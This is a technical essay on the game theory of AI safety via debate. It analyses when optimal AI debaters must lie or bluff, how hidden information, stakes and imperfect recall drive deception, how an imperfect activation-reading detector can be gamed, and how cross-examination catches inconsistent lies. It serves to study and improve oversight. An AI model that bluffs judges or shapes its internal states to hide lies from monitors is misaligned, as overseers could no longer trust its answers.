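Even with a late draw, the debaters may have to mix if there are more than two answers. In another invented example, the question is why a bridge had to close, and the true cause is corrosion in the cables. Lie 1 is that the bridge was overloaded. It loses to the truth by a margin *a*, because the judge can check the traffic records. Lie 2 is that the design was faulty. It beats the truth by a margin *c*, because refuting it takes more engineering than the debate has room for. But the judge prefers the simpler story about overloading to the one about the design, so lie 1 beats lie 2 by a margin *b*. Alice's payoffs are:

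| | Bob: truth | Bob: lie 1 | Bob: lie 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: truth** | 0 | *a* | −*c* |
| **Alice: lie 1** | −*a* | 0 | *b* |
| **Alice: lie 2** | *c* | −*b* | 0 |

Every answer loses to another, so a debater who always gave the same one would lose to an opponent who noticed. Suppose Bob gives the three answers with probabilities *t*, *x* and *y*. Alice then earns *ax* − *cy* from the truth, *by* − *at* from lie 1 and *ct* − *bx* from lie 2. At equilibrium all three must be zero, which gives

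```
truth:  t = b / (a + b + c)
lie 1:  x = c / (a + b + c)
lie 2:  y = a / (a + b + c)
```

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If all three margins are 0.2, the debaters tell the truth one time in three. If the judge then becomes much better at rejecting lie 1 in favor of the truth, raising *a* to 0.8, the probability of the truth falls to 1/6 and that of lie 2 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Lie 1 is the only answer that beats lie 2, so debaters must still give it sometimes. But it now loses more heavily to the truth, so it is worth giving only if lie 2 becomes more common relative to the truth.

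The judge's verdicts don't correct this. Each answer earns zero against the equilibrium mixture, so it wins half of its debates, counting a tie as half a win. The winning answer is therefore true as often as the debaters give the true answer, which here is one time in six. The judge would be right just as often by accepting Alice's answer without hearing the argument.

If the judge preferred the truth to lie 2 by any margin, the truth would beat every other answer and both debaters would tell it every time. But as *c* falls from 0.2 toward zero, the probability of the truth rises only from 1/6 to 1/5. A designer who tracked how often the debaters told the truth would therefore see almost no progress until the judge preferred the truth to lie 2.

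Duersch and colleagues show that a symmetric zero-sum game has no pure equilibrium, so players must mix, exactly when every move loses to some other move, as in rock-paper-scissors. Debaters therefore have to randomize their answers only if every answer, including the true one, can lose. Always giving the true answer is optimal exactly when no false answer beats it.

If the judge is decisive, so that the stronger of two different answers always wins, the table becomes a tournament game. Fisher and Ryan showed in 1992 that every such game has exactly one optimal strategy, as Brandl (2016) recounts in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993) also proved that the equilibrium is unique in *The Bipartisan Set of a Tournament Game*, and named the moves it plays with positive probability the "bipartisan set". If one answer beats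 all the others, it is the only member. Otherwise there are at least three members, because Brandl proves that a unique optimal strategy in a symmetric game always uses an odd number of moves. The debaters then have no choice about how often to lie, since an opponent could exploit any other probabilities.

Brandl also calculates how often mixing would arise if the payoffs were random and favored no answer. With *n* answers, each set containing an odd number of them has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the support. With three answers, the chance that a single answer beats the rest is 3 in 4, and the chance that the true answer does so is 1 in 4. With ten answers, the chance that any answer beats the rest is 10/512, or about 2 percent. A reasonable judge should do better than random payoffs, but cycles are probably still more likely on open-ended questions than on questions with few answers.

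A designer can remove the risk of a cycle by allowing only two answers. In the bridge example, both debaters would always tell the truth if the only false answer allowed were overloading, and would always lie if it were a design fault.

### When the answer is a number

Numerical answers have a natural order, which can prevent cycles. Duersch and colleagues prove that a finite symmetric zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium if its moves can be ordered so that the payoff against each opposing move has a single peak. The payoffs have this shape in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, where the debaters argue by revealing true features of the world.

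Each question in the model asks for the value of some function of the features, and each answer is a number between 0 and 1. The debaters take turns revealing features, *N* each. The judge then forms an estimate *E*, the average value of the function over all worlds that fit what the debaters revealed, weighted by how likely each world is. Like Sornwanee's human, the judge ignores the fact that the debaters chose the evidence. Alice's payoff is

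```
|E − Bob's answer|  −  |E − Alice's answer|
```

so she wins if her answer is closer to the judge's estimate.

The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it. Suppose the estimate ends at 0.4 if the debater pushing down speaks last, and at 0.7 if the debater pushing up does. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those from 0.4 to 0.7, inclusive. For example, if Alice says 0.5 and Bob says 0.8, she scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 when she speaks last and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 when he does. Her average is 0.1, which is how far Bob's answer is outside the interval. An answer outside the interval lowers a debater's average score by the same amount whatever the opponent says. All answers inside are equally good, so neither debater needs to randomize, although either may.

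The interval of optimal answers may not contain the true value. If the true value is 0.5, a debater can answer truthfully and still play optimally, but answering 0.7 would do just as well. If the true value is 0.9, it lies outside the interval, so every optimal answer is false.

Even here, the last speaker has to randomize if the debaters know the speaking order in advance. When both answers are inside the interval, the last speaker gains the distance between them, so it benefits from answering far from the first speaker. Kovařík and Carey note that its optimal strategy is to choose each end of the interval, 0.4 or 0.7, with equal probability. The first speaker can always answer with the midpoint, 0.55, and lose 0.15 whichever end the last speaker chooses.

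#### Questions that reward a wrong answer

The most awkward of Kovařík and Carey's examples is the exclusive-or question, which asks whether an odd number of features in a certain group are present. The true value is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. The judge initially thinks each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, so the judge's estimate stays at ½ until they have seen every feature in the group.

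Suppose three features matter and each debater can reveal only two, so neither can reveal all three alone. A debater who would lose if the truth were revealed can use its turns to reveal irrelevant features instead. The estimate therefore stays at ½, which is the only optimal answer even though both debaters know that the true value is 0 or 1. A debater who gave the true value against an opponent who said ½ would lose by ½. Both debaters therefore give the same wrong answer every time, without randomizing.

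The opposite extreme occurs when the group has more features than the debaters can reveal and all of them are present, but the judge expects nearly all of them to be absent. Each new feature then moves the judge from near-certainty that the number of present features is even to near-certainty that it is odd, or back again. The last speaker controls the result because it can reveal either one more relevant feature or an irrelevant one. With a random order, the interval of optimal answers therefore covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. With a known order, the last speaker would choose an answer near 0 or near 1 with equal probability, so it would be almost exactly right half the time and almost as wrong as possible the other half.

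Kovařík and Carey suggest using the last speaker's advantage to detect such failures. If reversing the order changes the payoffs a lot, the interval is wide, and some optimal answer must be wrong by at least half the interval's width. But a small change doesn't show that the answers are accurate. In the exclusive-or debate with the estimate stuck at ½, the interval is a single point and the order makes no difference, yet the answer is still wrong by ½.

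#### When there is one optimal answer

More time can solve the problem if it lets each debater reveal every feature the answer depends on. Either debater can then settle the question alone, and the true value is the only optimal answer. If there is even one more relevant feature than a debater can reveal, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

The optimal answer is also unique when the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no fact. Each feature then multiplies the odds of "yes" by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard, so each side presents its strongest evidence and the order doesn't matter. Suppose the odds start even. Three features favor "yes", multiplying its odds by 8, 2 and 2, and three favor "no", each dividing the odds by 4. If these are all the relevant features, the correct odds are 32 to 64, a probability of 1/3. With one turn each, the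 odds become 8 to 4, so the optimal answer is 2/3. With two turns each, the odds are 16 to 16 and the optimal answer is 1/2. It reaches 1/3 only with three turns each. Debaters don't need to randomize in any of these debates, but the answer they give in the two shorter ones is wrong.

#### What the model leaves out

Feature debate can't show whether debaters would lie in their arguments, because Kovařík and Carey allow only true statements about features. Debaters can still use true statements to stall. One might reveal a problem that would overturn the answer, forcing the other to spend a turn revealing a fix. In a short debate, a debater defending a false answer can win by stalling until the debate ends.

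Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model because the judge could catch them, but the judge can catch only lies that it can test directly. In a debate about a photograph, one debater might claim that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other that it is a collar on a white cat. They might need several more statements to narrow the dispute to a single pixel that the judge can inspect. The model has no such broad claims, so its debaters can't contradict earlier commitments, although Kovařík and Carey think these commitments are probably critical to the success of debate.

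## Hidden information: when an optimal debater bluffs

Taking turns removes the need to randomize only if both debaters know the same things. When Alice knows something that Bob doesn't, she can lose points by being honest, for the same reason that a poker player who bets only on good hands wins little with them. The other players learn to fold whenever she bets.

### A one-card game

A standard one-card poker game, relabelled here as a debate, shows how this works. Alice makes a claim that is true with probability ½. She knows whether it is true, but Bob doesn't. Each of them stakes 1 point. Alice can tell the judge what she knows, which wins her 1 point if the claim is true and loses her 1 if it is false. Or she can confidently assert that the claim is true, which raises the stake by *s*. Bob then either accepts the assertion, losing his 1 point, or challenges it. If he challenges it, the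 judge checks the claim and awards 1 + *s* points to whoever was right.

If the claim is true, Alice asserts it, because she then gets at least 1 point. Her only real decision comes when the claim is false. Her payoffs are:

| | Bob accepts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim, asserted** | +1 | +(1 + *s*) |
| **False claim, asserted** | +1 | −(1 + *s*) |
| **False claim, conceded** | −1 | −1 |

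The first two rows form a single information set for Bob, since he hears the same words in both.

Let *s* = 1. If Alice concedes every false claim, Bob can safely accept every assertion, and she averages 0. If she asserts every false claim, Bob can challenge everything, and she wins 2 points as often as she loses 2, so she again averages 0. She can do better by mixing the two plans.

Let *b* be the probability that she asserts a false claim, *f* the resulting share of her assertions that are false, and *c* the probability that Bob challenges. If *f* were so low that Bob preferred to accept, he would accept everything, and Alice would then assert every false claim. If *f* were so high that he preferred to challenge, he would challenge everything, and she would stop. At equilibrium Bob is therefore indifferent, and so is Alice when her claim is false:

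```
Bob:    accepting = challenging      -1 = 2f - 2(1 - f)     so  f = 1/4
        share of false assertions     f = b / (1 + b)       so  b = 1/3
Alice:  conceding = asserting        -1 = (1 - c) - 2c      so  c = 2/3
```

Alice asserts a third of the false claims, a quarter of her confident assertions are false, and Bob challenges two-thirds of her assertions. When a claim is false, she loses 1 point on average whether or not she asserts it. When a claim is true, she gains an average of ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 5/3 points. The value of the game to her is therefore ½ × 5/3 − ½ × 1 = 1/3.

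This is Alice's only optimal strategy, so she has to lie even though the debaters speak in turn. Lying raises her score on true claims from 1 to 5/3, because Bob now has to challenge some of them. It doesn't raise her score on false claims, so a designer who looked only at those would see no advantage in lying.

### Why higher stakes produce more bluffing

For any stake, the same two conditions give

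```
b = s / (2 + s)          c = 2 / (2 + s)
```

and the value of the game is also *s*/(2 + *s*). With *s* = 0.2, Alice asserts one false claim in 11. With *s* = 8, she asserts four in five, and Bob challenges only one assertion in five. A higher stake punishes exposed lies more heavily, but it also punishes Bob more heavily for challenging a true claim. He needs stronger grounds for suspicion before he will challenge, so Alice can lie more often before he does.

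A designer could set the two penalties separately. If Alice loses 1 + *L* points for an exposed lie and Bob loses 1 + *M* for a mistaken challenge, she asserts a false claim with probability *M*/(2 + *L*), as long as this is below 1, and he challenges with probability 2/(2 + *L*). The table compares several scoring rules. The first three columns of numbers are Alice's points, and the last column is the share of all false claims that she asserts and Bob accepts.

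| Scoring rule | Lie exposed | True claim challenged | False claim conceded | False claims asserted | Assertions challenged | False claims that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *s* = 1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Higher stake for both | −3 | +3 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Higher penalty for lies only | −3 | +2 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Cheaper mistaken challenges | −2 | +1.5 | −1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/18 |
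| Milder loss for conceding | −2 | +2 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Punishing only the liar makes Alice lie less, but Bob also challenges less, so slightly more false claims win than under the original rule. Reducing the penalty for mistaken challenges works better because it halves Alice's lying without reducing Bob's challenges.

In the last row, a milder loss for conceding doesn't change how often Alice lies, although it was enough to exclude lying in the holiday debate, where Bob could refute the false objection. Here, Alice lies just often enough to keep Bob indifferent between accepting and challenging, and the score for a concession doesn't affect that choice. But Bob challenges less often, so more false claims win.

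When only winning or losing counts and Bob loses nothing by challenging, *s* is zero. Bob can then challenge everything, and his opponent may lie but doesn't need to. Stakes appear when the judge scores confidence. Irving and colleagues consider requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Stakes also appear when challenges are scarce, because a debater who uses one of its few turns to question a true statement has one fewer for the next lie.

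### When Bob knows the truth or can check it

If Bob knows whether the claim is true, he challenges every false assertion and accepts every true one. Alice then loses 1 + *s* points if she asserts a false claim but only 1 if she concedes, so she concedes. She averages 0, compared with −*s*/2 if she asserted every false claim. This gap *D* of *s*/2 rules out lying, and a higher stake now strengthens the deterrent.

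Bob can also do without this knowledge if he can check the claim for free before he responds. If a check costs him a small fee *k*, the bluffing returns in proportion. Suppose *s* = 1 and Bob pays the fee to Alice, which keeps the game zero-sum. Checking earns him 2 − *k* when the claim is false and costs him 1 + *k* when it is true, compared with a loss of 1 for accepting. He is indifferent when

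```
f(2 - k) - (1 - f)(1 + k) = -1          so  f = k/3
```

With a checking fee of 0.1, Alice asserts only one in 29 of the claims that are false, and one in 30 of her assertions is false. Above a fee of 0.75, Bob would rather challenge without checking, and Alice goes back to asserting one false claim in three. A designer who can't tell Bob which claims are true could still greatly reduce bluffing by lowering the fee.

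The 2018 paper describes a game in which the debaters do have this knowledge. Two people look at a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice misstates the color of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so Irving and colleagues treat his failure to do so as an admission that she is right. They played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, provided the debaters knew how to play.

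Bob's silence counts as an admission only because he can see the photograph. If he had a blurred copy, he might stay silent because Alice is probably right and he can reveal only one pixel. In the one-card game, the judge learns nothing from his choice to accept, because he chooses without knowing whether the claim is true. A quarter of the claims he accepts are false, the same share as among those he challenges.

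### Where private knowledge comes from

Kovařík and Carey also describe an extension of their model in which each debater observes the world only imperfectly. They consider this especially relevant to questions about human preferences, such as where a user should eat. One debater might have learned from an earlier conversation that the user dislikes fish, while the other has to guess.

Limited computation can have the same effect even when both debaters have identical evidence. Suppose Alice has finished a long calculation that Bob has no time to repeat. She knows whether the result she states is correct, but Bob can only estimate how often someone in her position would lie. Training one network to play both debaters doesn't remove this difference, because the two copies can work through different parts of a problem. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard to find, are a related difficulty.

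A debater may also be unsure what its opponent can refute. Suppose both debaters know that Alice's claim is false, but Bob has a convincing rebuttal with probability *r*, and only he knows whether he has one. He challenges when he has a rebuttal and accepts when he doesn't. Asserting the claim earns Alice (1 − *r*) − *r*(1 + *s*) on average, which is better than the −1 for conceding whenever *r* is less than 2/(2 + *s*). With *s* = 1, she always lies if Bob can refute fewer than two-thirds of such claims, and never lies if he can refute more. Alice is gambling on Bob's ability, and neither debater randomizes. A higher stake makes lying less attractive, because Bob never challenges mistakenly and so only Alice risks losing the stake.

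The last turn of a debate is an extreme case because Bob cannot respond, so *r* is effectively zero. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters can make much bolder claims when they are certain their opponent can't react.

All these examples assume that the judge can recognize the truth after a successful challenge. Irving and colleagues give the counterexample of a coin flip that nobody reveals. If Alice knows that the coin landed tails but claims heads, the judge can only guess after a challenge. Lying earns her an average of 0 if Bob challenges and +1 if he accepts, while conceding earns her −1. She therefore lies every time, and the judge learns nothing about the coin from the debate.

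### Sharing activations

Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater see the other's earlier activations (the numbers its network computed), which would make the two something like a single agent competing against itself. Training would treat these activations as fixed, so that one debater doesn't learn to adjust its own thoughts to manipulate the other's moves. Irving and colleagues expect intentional lies to become "trivial to discover if not to refute". They note that sharing makes no theoretical difference to debaters with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything anyway.

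In the one-card game, reliable access to Alice's thoughts would give Bob the knowledge he lacks, and bluffing would disappear. Unreliable access could make it worse. Suppose *s* = 1 and Bob reads Alice's activations with a detector that flags 90 percent of her false assertions and 10 percent of her true ones. He now challenges only flagged assertions, and he is indifferent about challenging them when a quarter are false:

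```
0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1) = 1/4          so  b = 1/27
```

Alice asserts about 4 percent of her false claims, down from 33 percent without the detector.

If the detector flags only 60 percent of false assertions, however, she asserts 75 percent of them. Bob has to challenge two-thirds of her lies to deter her, so challenging every flagged assertion is not enough. The unflagged ones are more credible than before, and Alice can add lies to them until a quarter are false and Bob starts challenging some of those too:

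```
0.4b / (0.4b + 0.9) = 1/4          so  b = 3/4
```

Bob still benefits from the detector, because it lowers the value of the game to Alice from 1/3 to 1/8. The judge does worse, since a quarter of all false claims now win, up from a ninth. A higher stake can reverse this. With *s* = 2, Bob only has to challenge half of her lies to deter her, which the same detector allows, and she asserts just one false claim in 12. A detector therefore reduces lying only if it is accurate enough for the stake.

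A perfect detector lets Bob know that Alice is lying, but he can still refute her only with probability *r*. Letting each debater see the other's activations may also help Alice. Suppose Bob can refute 80 percent of her false claims. With *s* = 1, she concedes them all if she can't tell which ones he can refute. If his activations show which rebuttals he has prepared, she can lie on the remaining 20 percent and win every time. Activations from earlier steps may not reveal this, since Bob hasn't yet heard the lie, but they could if he had already thought about the topic.

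Training could also make the activations harder to read. Treating them as fixed prevents one kind of manipulation, but Alice still gets more reward when Bob misses her lies, so training that rewards winning would tend to favor internal states that hide those lies. The proposal is most promising where Bob can already refute most lies once he notices them, and where someone can measure how many he notices during training.

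### Lying to catch up

A debater who is losing may also lie because, as Irving and colleagues observe, a more uncertain outcome helps it. Suppose the judge scores Alice's performance from −1 to 1, and she wins if her score is above zero. If she argues honestly, she will score −0.2 and lose. If she lies, she has a one in four chance of succeeding and scoring 0.4. Otherwise, Bob exposes the lie and she scores −0.8. Lying lowers her expected score from −0.2 to −0.5 but raises her chance of winning from 0 to 25 percent. If only winning matters, she will lie every time she is in this position.

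With graded scores, Alice gets −0.2 for honesty and −0.5 for the lie, so she is honest. Graded scores require more information from the judge, and Irving and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to ask people for them. They also suggest that noisy verdicts could serve the same purpose. For example, if Alice wins with probability ½ plus half her score, she has a 40 percent chance of winning if she is honest and a 25 percent chance if she lies.

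Graded scores remove this incentive for desperate lies because the lie lowers Alice's average score, but they don't remove bluffs that come from private knowledge. The one-card game already has graded payoffs, and Alice still has to bluff to play optimally. Conceding in that game loses 1 point for certain, while a bluff wins 1 point a third of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, so both average −1.

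### Private messages to the judge

Hidden information can also make debate more powerful if the judge controls it. Complexity theorists study this possibility in *refereed games*. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, define one as a conversation between a judge with limited computing power, called the verifier, and two provers with unlimited power. One prover argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and neither sees the other's messages to and from the verifier.

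With private messages, polynomially many rounds and provers who remember everything, the class of problems debate can decide changes from PSPACE to EXP, the class a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger, but nobody has proved this.

Several papers together establish the result. Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that computes an optimal behavioral strategy for a zero-sum game with perfect recall, in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. A refereed game's tree is at most exponentially large, so the algorithm solves the game in exponential time. The other direction is that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP, and its proof depends on how clearly the two answers must differ.

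Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied how imperfect information and imperfect recall change what such games can decide. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, reports that the three obtained EXP for an exact version with perfect recall. In that version, the prover arguing for "yes" can secure at least a ½ chance of winning when the answer is "yes", but less than ½ when it is "no". The difference could be far too small to notice from a few debates. Feige and Kilian later proved the same result for a version that requires a chance of at least 2/3 in the first case and at most 1/3 in the second. Their version is closer to what a debate designer needs, because the winner of a single debate is good evidence of the right answer.

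Debates with private messages reach EXP only if the judge can ask follow-up questions. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige and Kilian with proving that one private round, in which the judge asks each prover a question and each replies, gives exactly PSPACE, the same as a long public debate. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, reported that it was still unknown what a fixed number of turns greater than two could decide.

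Feigenbaum calls mixed strategies essential to these games. For example, a verifier could privately ask each prover to say heads or tails and rule for "yes" if the replies match, which is matching pennies again. With only pure strategies, neither prover could guarantee a win, so the game would not settle the question. If the provers can randomize, every such game has a value by the minimax theorem, and that value can be used in the definition to separate "yes" from "no". Randomizing also makes optimal play harder to write down. Feigenbaum notes that a pure strategy can be exponentially long and an arbitrary mixed strategy doubly exponentially long. Koller and Megiddo avoid the doubly exponential length by computing a behavioral strategy, which needs only a set of probabilities for each information set.

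The definition has to allow randomization, but an honest prover in a particular protocol may not need it. Kol and Raz describe a one-round protocol for checking the output of a large logical circuit. The verifier sends one prover a set of random curves and the other a set of random points and lines, and asks for polynomials that describe the circuit's values along them. Each request has one correct answer, which the honest prover gives every time. A false polynomial agrees with the correct one at only a few points. The verifier compares the two provers' replies at points it has kept secret, so a liar can't arrange for a false polynomial to be correct at those points. The verifier reaches the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/log *S*, where *S* is the size of the circuit. In the one-card game, the debater who may lie holds the secret and has to bluff to make full use of it, but here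 the verifier holds the secret and the honest prover can win with a fixed, truthful reply.

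## Debaters that forget: perfect recall, copies and cross-examination

Kuhn's theorem lets a debater replace one random draw before the debate with separate draws at each statement. This replacement can fail if the debater forgets its earlier choices, because it then can't coordinate its later statements with the earlier ones as a single draw would.

### Two copies and a hidden bit

In a game made up for illustration, two copies of Alice sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each copy chooses 0 or 1, and Bob guesses a bit without seeing either choice. Alice wins if both copies choose the same bit and Bob guesses the other one. Her payoff is her probability of winning.

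Suppose both copies can see the same coin and Bob can't. They both choose 0 if it lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. They always agree, and Bob guesses wrong half the time whatever he does, so Alice secures 1/2.

Without the shared coin, let the copies choose 1 with probabilities *p* and *q*. Alice's chances of winning are

```
Bob guesses 0:   p × q
Bob guesses 1:   (1 − p) × (1 − q)
```

These two numbers multiply to *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Alice reaches 1/4 with two fair coins and can't guarantee more.

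But no single strategy lets Bob limit her to 1/4. Whatever probabilities he uses, he guesses one of the bits at most half the time, and if both copies always choose that bit, Alice wins at least half the time. In an equilibrium, she would therefore have to win with probability at least 1/2, since otherwise she would change her strategy. She would also have to win with probability at most 1/4, since otherwise Bob would change his. Both can't be true, so there is no equilibrium in behavioral strategies. The minimax theorem still holds because it concerns mixed strategies, and a mixed strategy gives Alice the shared coin.

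If everyone tosses fair coins, Alice wins a quarter of the time, but she could win half the time by choosing 0 in both rooms. Bob would then always guess 0, Alice would switch both copies to 1, and Bob would follow. No pair of strategies is even close to an equilibrium. For any pair, the amounts Alice and Bob could each gain by changing strategy add up to at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so at least one of them can gain 1/8 or more. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, a zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold that player to.

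### Theories of the forgetful player

Game theorists treat Alice's two copies as one player who forgets her first choice before making the second. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) credits John Isbell with a similar reading in 1957. In his version, the player is an organization whose agents have the same interests but may be unable to communicate.

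Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, used a counterexample to show that games with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies. Tewolde and colleagues present a version of it as a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice, and the shot goes wide if the choices differ. The game would have an equilibrium if she could draw "left twice" or "right twice" with equal probability. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such draws because they would amount to a form of memory, a point that *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) also makes. Whether copies of an AI debater could make such draws depends on whether the designer gives them a shared source of randomness.

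Forgetting can also make chance useful when there is no opponent. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, but can't tell the two exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If he exits with probability 1/3 each time he reaches an exit, he averages

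```
(2/3 × 1/3) × 4  +  (2/3 × 2/3) × 1  =  4/3
```

Piccione and Rubinstein call a player *absentminded* if it can't tell whether it has already faced the same decision. A lone player needs to randomize only in this case, a result they attribute to Isbell. If it forgets in other ways, it always has a pure strategy that does at least as well as any behavioral one.

Piccione and Rubinstein found it paradoxical that the driver would want to change his plan on reaching an exit, although he had learned nothing unexpected. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver's considerations when planning differ from those at an exit, but are not inconsistent with them. Tewolde and colleagues argue that AI agents should judge each choice by its effect on the payoff expected before play begins. By that standard, 1/3 is the right probability.

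Forgetting also makes good strategies hard to find. Koller and Megiddo's fast algorithm for zero-sum games relies on perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, without perfect recall, deciding whether a behavioral equilibrium exists is complete for a class of problems that theorists believe is larger than NP. Allowing mixed strategies guarantees an equilibrium, but *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that computing one is still NP-hard. These are worst-case results, so a particular debate might be easy to solve. But in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even with only one forgetful player, a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems.

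A weaker kind of equilibrium always exists. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) builds on an approach that treats a player's separate decisions as if different people made them. In the bit game, everyone flipping a fair coin satisfies this weaker condition, because a copy that changed only its own choice would still match the other half the time.

A debater that always lies can also meet the weaker condition. In an example adapted from Tewolde and colleagues, Alice scores 2 if both copies tell the truth, 1 if both tell the same lie and 0 if they disagree. If both lie and only one switches to the truth, her score falls from 1 to 0. Copies of one network change together in training, but small changes toward the truth may also lower her score. If each copy tells the truth with probability *p*, Alice averages 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)², which falls as *p*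 rises from 0 to 1/3. Training by small improvements would therefore push a debater that started with *p* below 1/3 toward always lying.

### Which AI debaters forget

Perfect recall requires players to remember what they knew and did. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that it also requires them to tell past, present and future apart. AI debaters can fail to meet any of these conditions.

Random sampling alone doesn't make a debater forget its moves. If a language model samples each token with the whole transcript in its context, it still has access to every token it sampled earlier. The same is true of its private reasoning if that stays in the context too.

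A debater forgets if its private reasoning is deleted between turns. Suppose Alice privately picks one of two stories to defend and makes an opening statement that fits both. If the system then deletes her reasoning, she can read what she said but not what she picked, so she has to pick again. She can't record her choice in the public transcript without revealing it to Bob. She would also lose any conclusions she had reached about which of Bob's objections were sound, although she might be able to work them out again.

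Truncated context can remove public statements as well. If a debate outgrows the amount of text the model can read, Alice may contradict an early claim that the judge still remembers. A truthful debater is less likely to contradict itself this way, because it can often work out the same answer again from the facts, while a liar has no facts from which to reconstruct an invented detail.

Copies questioned separately share everything up to the moment of copying, but none knows what the others answered afterwards. If the questioner asks identical copies the same question, each is also in the position of the absent-minded driver, since it can't tell whether it has already answered.

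Designers sometimes want an AI system to forget. Tewolde and colleagues give the examples of protecting private data and of testing an agent in simulation, where it must not remember whether it has been in a simulation before. In debate, a designer can use forgetting to expose evasive answers.

### Cross-examination

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people on tricky physics questions. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters could often avoid committing to a definite position. The team then made each round narrow the dispute to one contested claim, but this exposed a problem with ambiguity.

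One debate question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement increases, or the ice together with the air, whose displacement doesn't. Only an increase in the total would make the water spill. If the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement, the dishonest one could say she had meant the ice alone. If he attacked the step from displacement to spilling, she could say she had meant the ice and air together. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so the honest debater could rarely explain the switch clearly enough for the judge.

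*Cross-examination* lets a debater question an earlier version of its opponent. The procedure is as follows.

1. Bob chooses something Alice wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of Alice as she was just after writing it.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
4. Bob may ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

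Barnes and Christiano (2020) stress in *Debate update* that the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers the current attack. Bob attacks the step to spilling if Alice's copies usually say "the ice alone", and the claim about displacement if they usually say "the ice and the air". If a copy contradicts what Alice says later, he shows the judge the contradiction. When the copies give an answer more than half the time, asking ten times will produce it at least once with probability above 99.9 percent.

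Barnes and colleagues also argue that cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. They assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and know everything the other knows, so the honest one can predict how the other's copies will answer. In practice, they found the mechanism promising in several examples but report no measured improvement in judges' accuracy.

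People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes. In one, which they had not tested, each debater has a partner who waits outside. If Alice seems to have changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner then sees both answers, and Bob's team wins if his partner can tell which came from Alice's partner.

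### Random lies under questioning

If Alice always gives the one true answer, her copies always agree. Suppose instead that she has *k* equally useful false stories, and each copy picks one independently and uniformly at random. Two copies then tell the same story with probability 1/*k*. With ten stories, two copies agree 10 percent of the time, and three all agree 1 percent of the time.

If each copy of Alice instead lies with probability *p*, always telling the same lie, two copies contradict each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18 percent when *p* is 0.1, 50 percent when *p* is 0.5, 18 percent again when *p* is 0.9, and zero when she always lies. Cross-examination therefore penalizes her for mixing truth with lies, but not for always lying, which makes her as consistent as a truthful debater.

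Only choices made after copying are independent. If Alice tosses a coin to decide between Alaska and Bali, every copy can read the answer she gave. Cross-examination therefore affects the details Alice left open, but it doesn't stop debaters from choosing their opening answers at random, as they had to when three explanations for a bridge closure beat one another in a cycle.

Another made-up game shows how independent copies can change the incentive to lie. Two copies of Alice each give either a true account of an event or one particular false account, and she loses if they differ. Bob has time to prepare an attack on only one of the accounts. When the copies agree, Alice's chances of winning are:

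| | Bob prepares against the truth | Bob prepares against the lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Both tell the truth** | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Both lie** | 1 | 0 |

With a shared source of randomness that Bob can't see, Alice does best by telling the truth with probability 5/7 and lying with probability 2/7. She then wins about 71 percent of the time, whatever Bob prepares.

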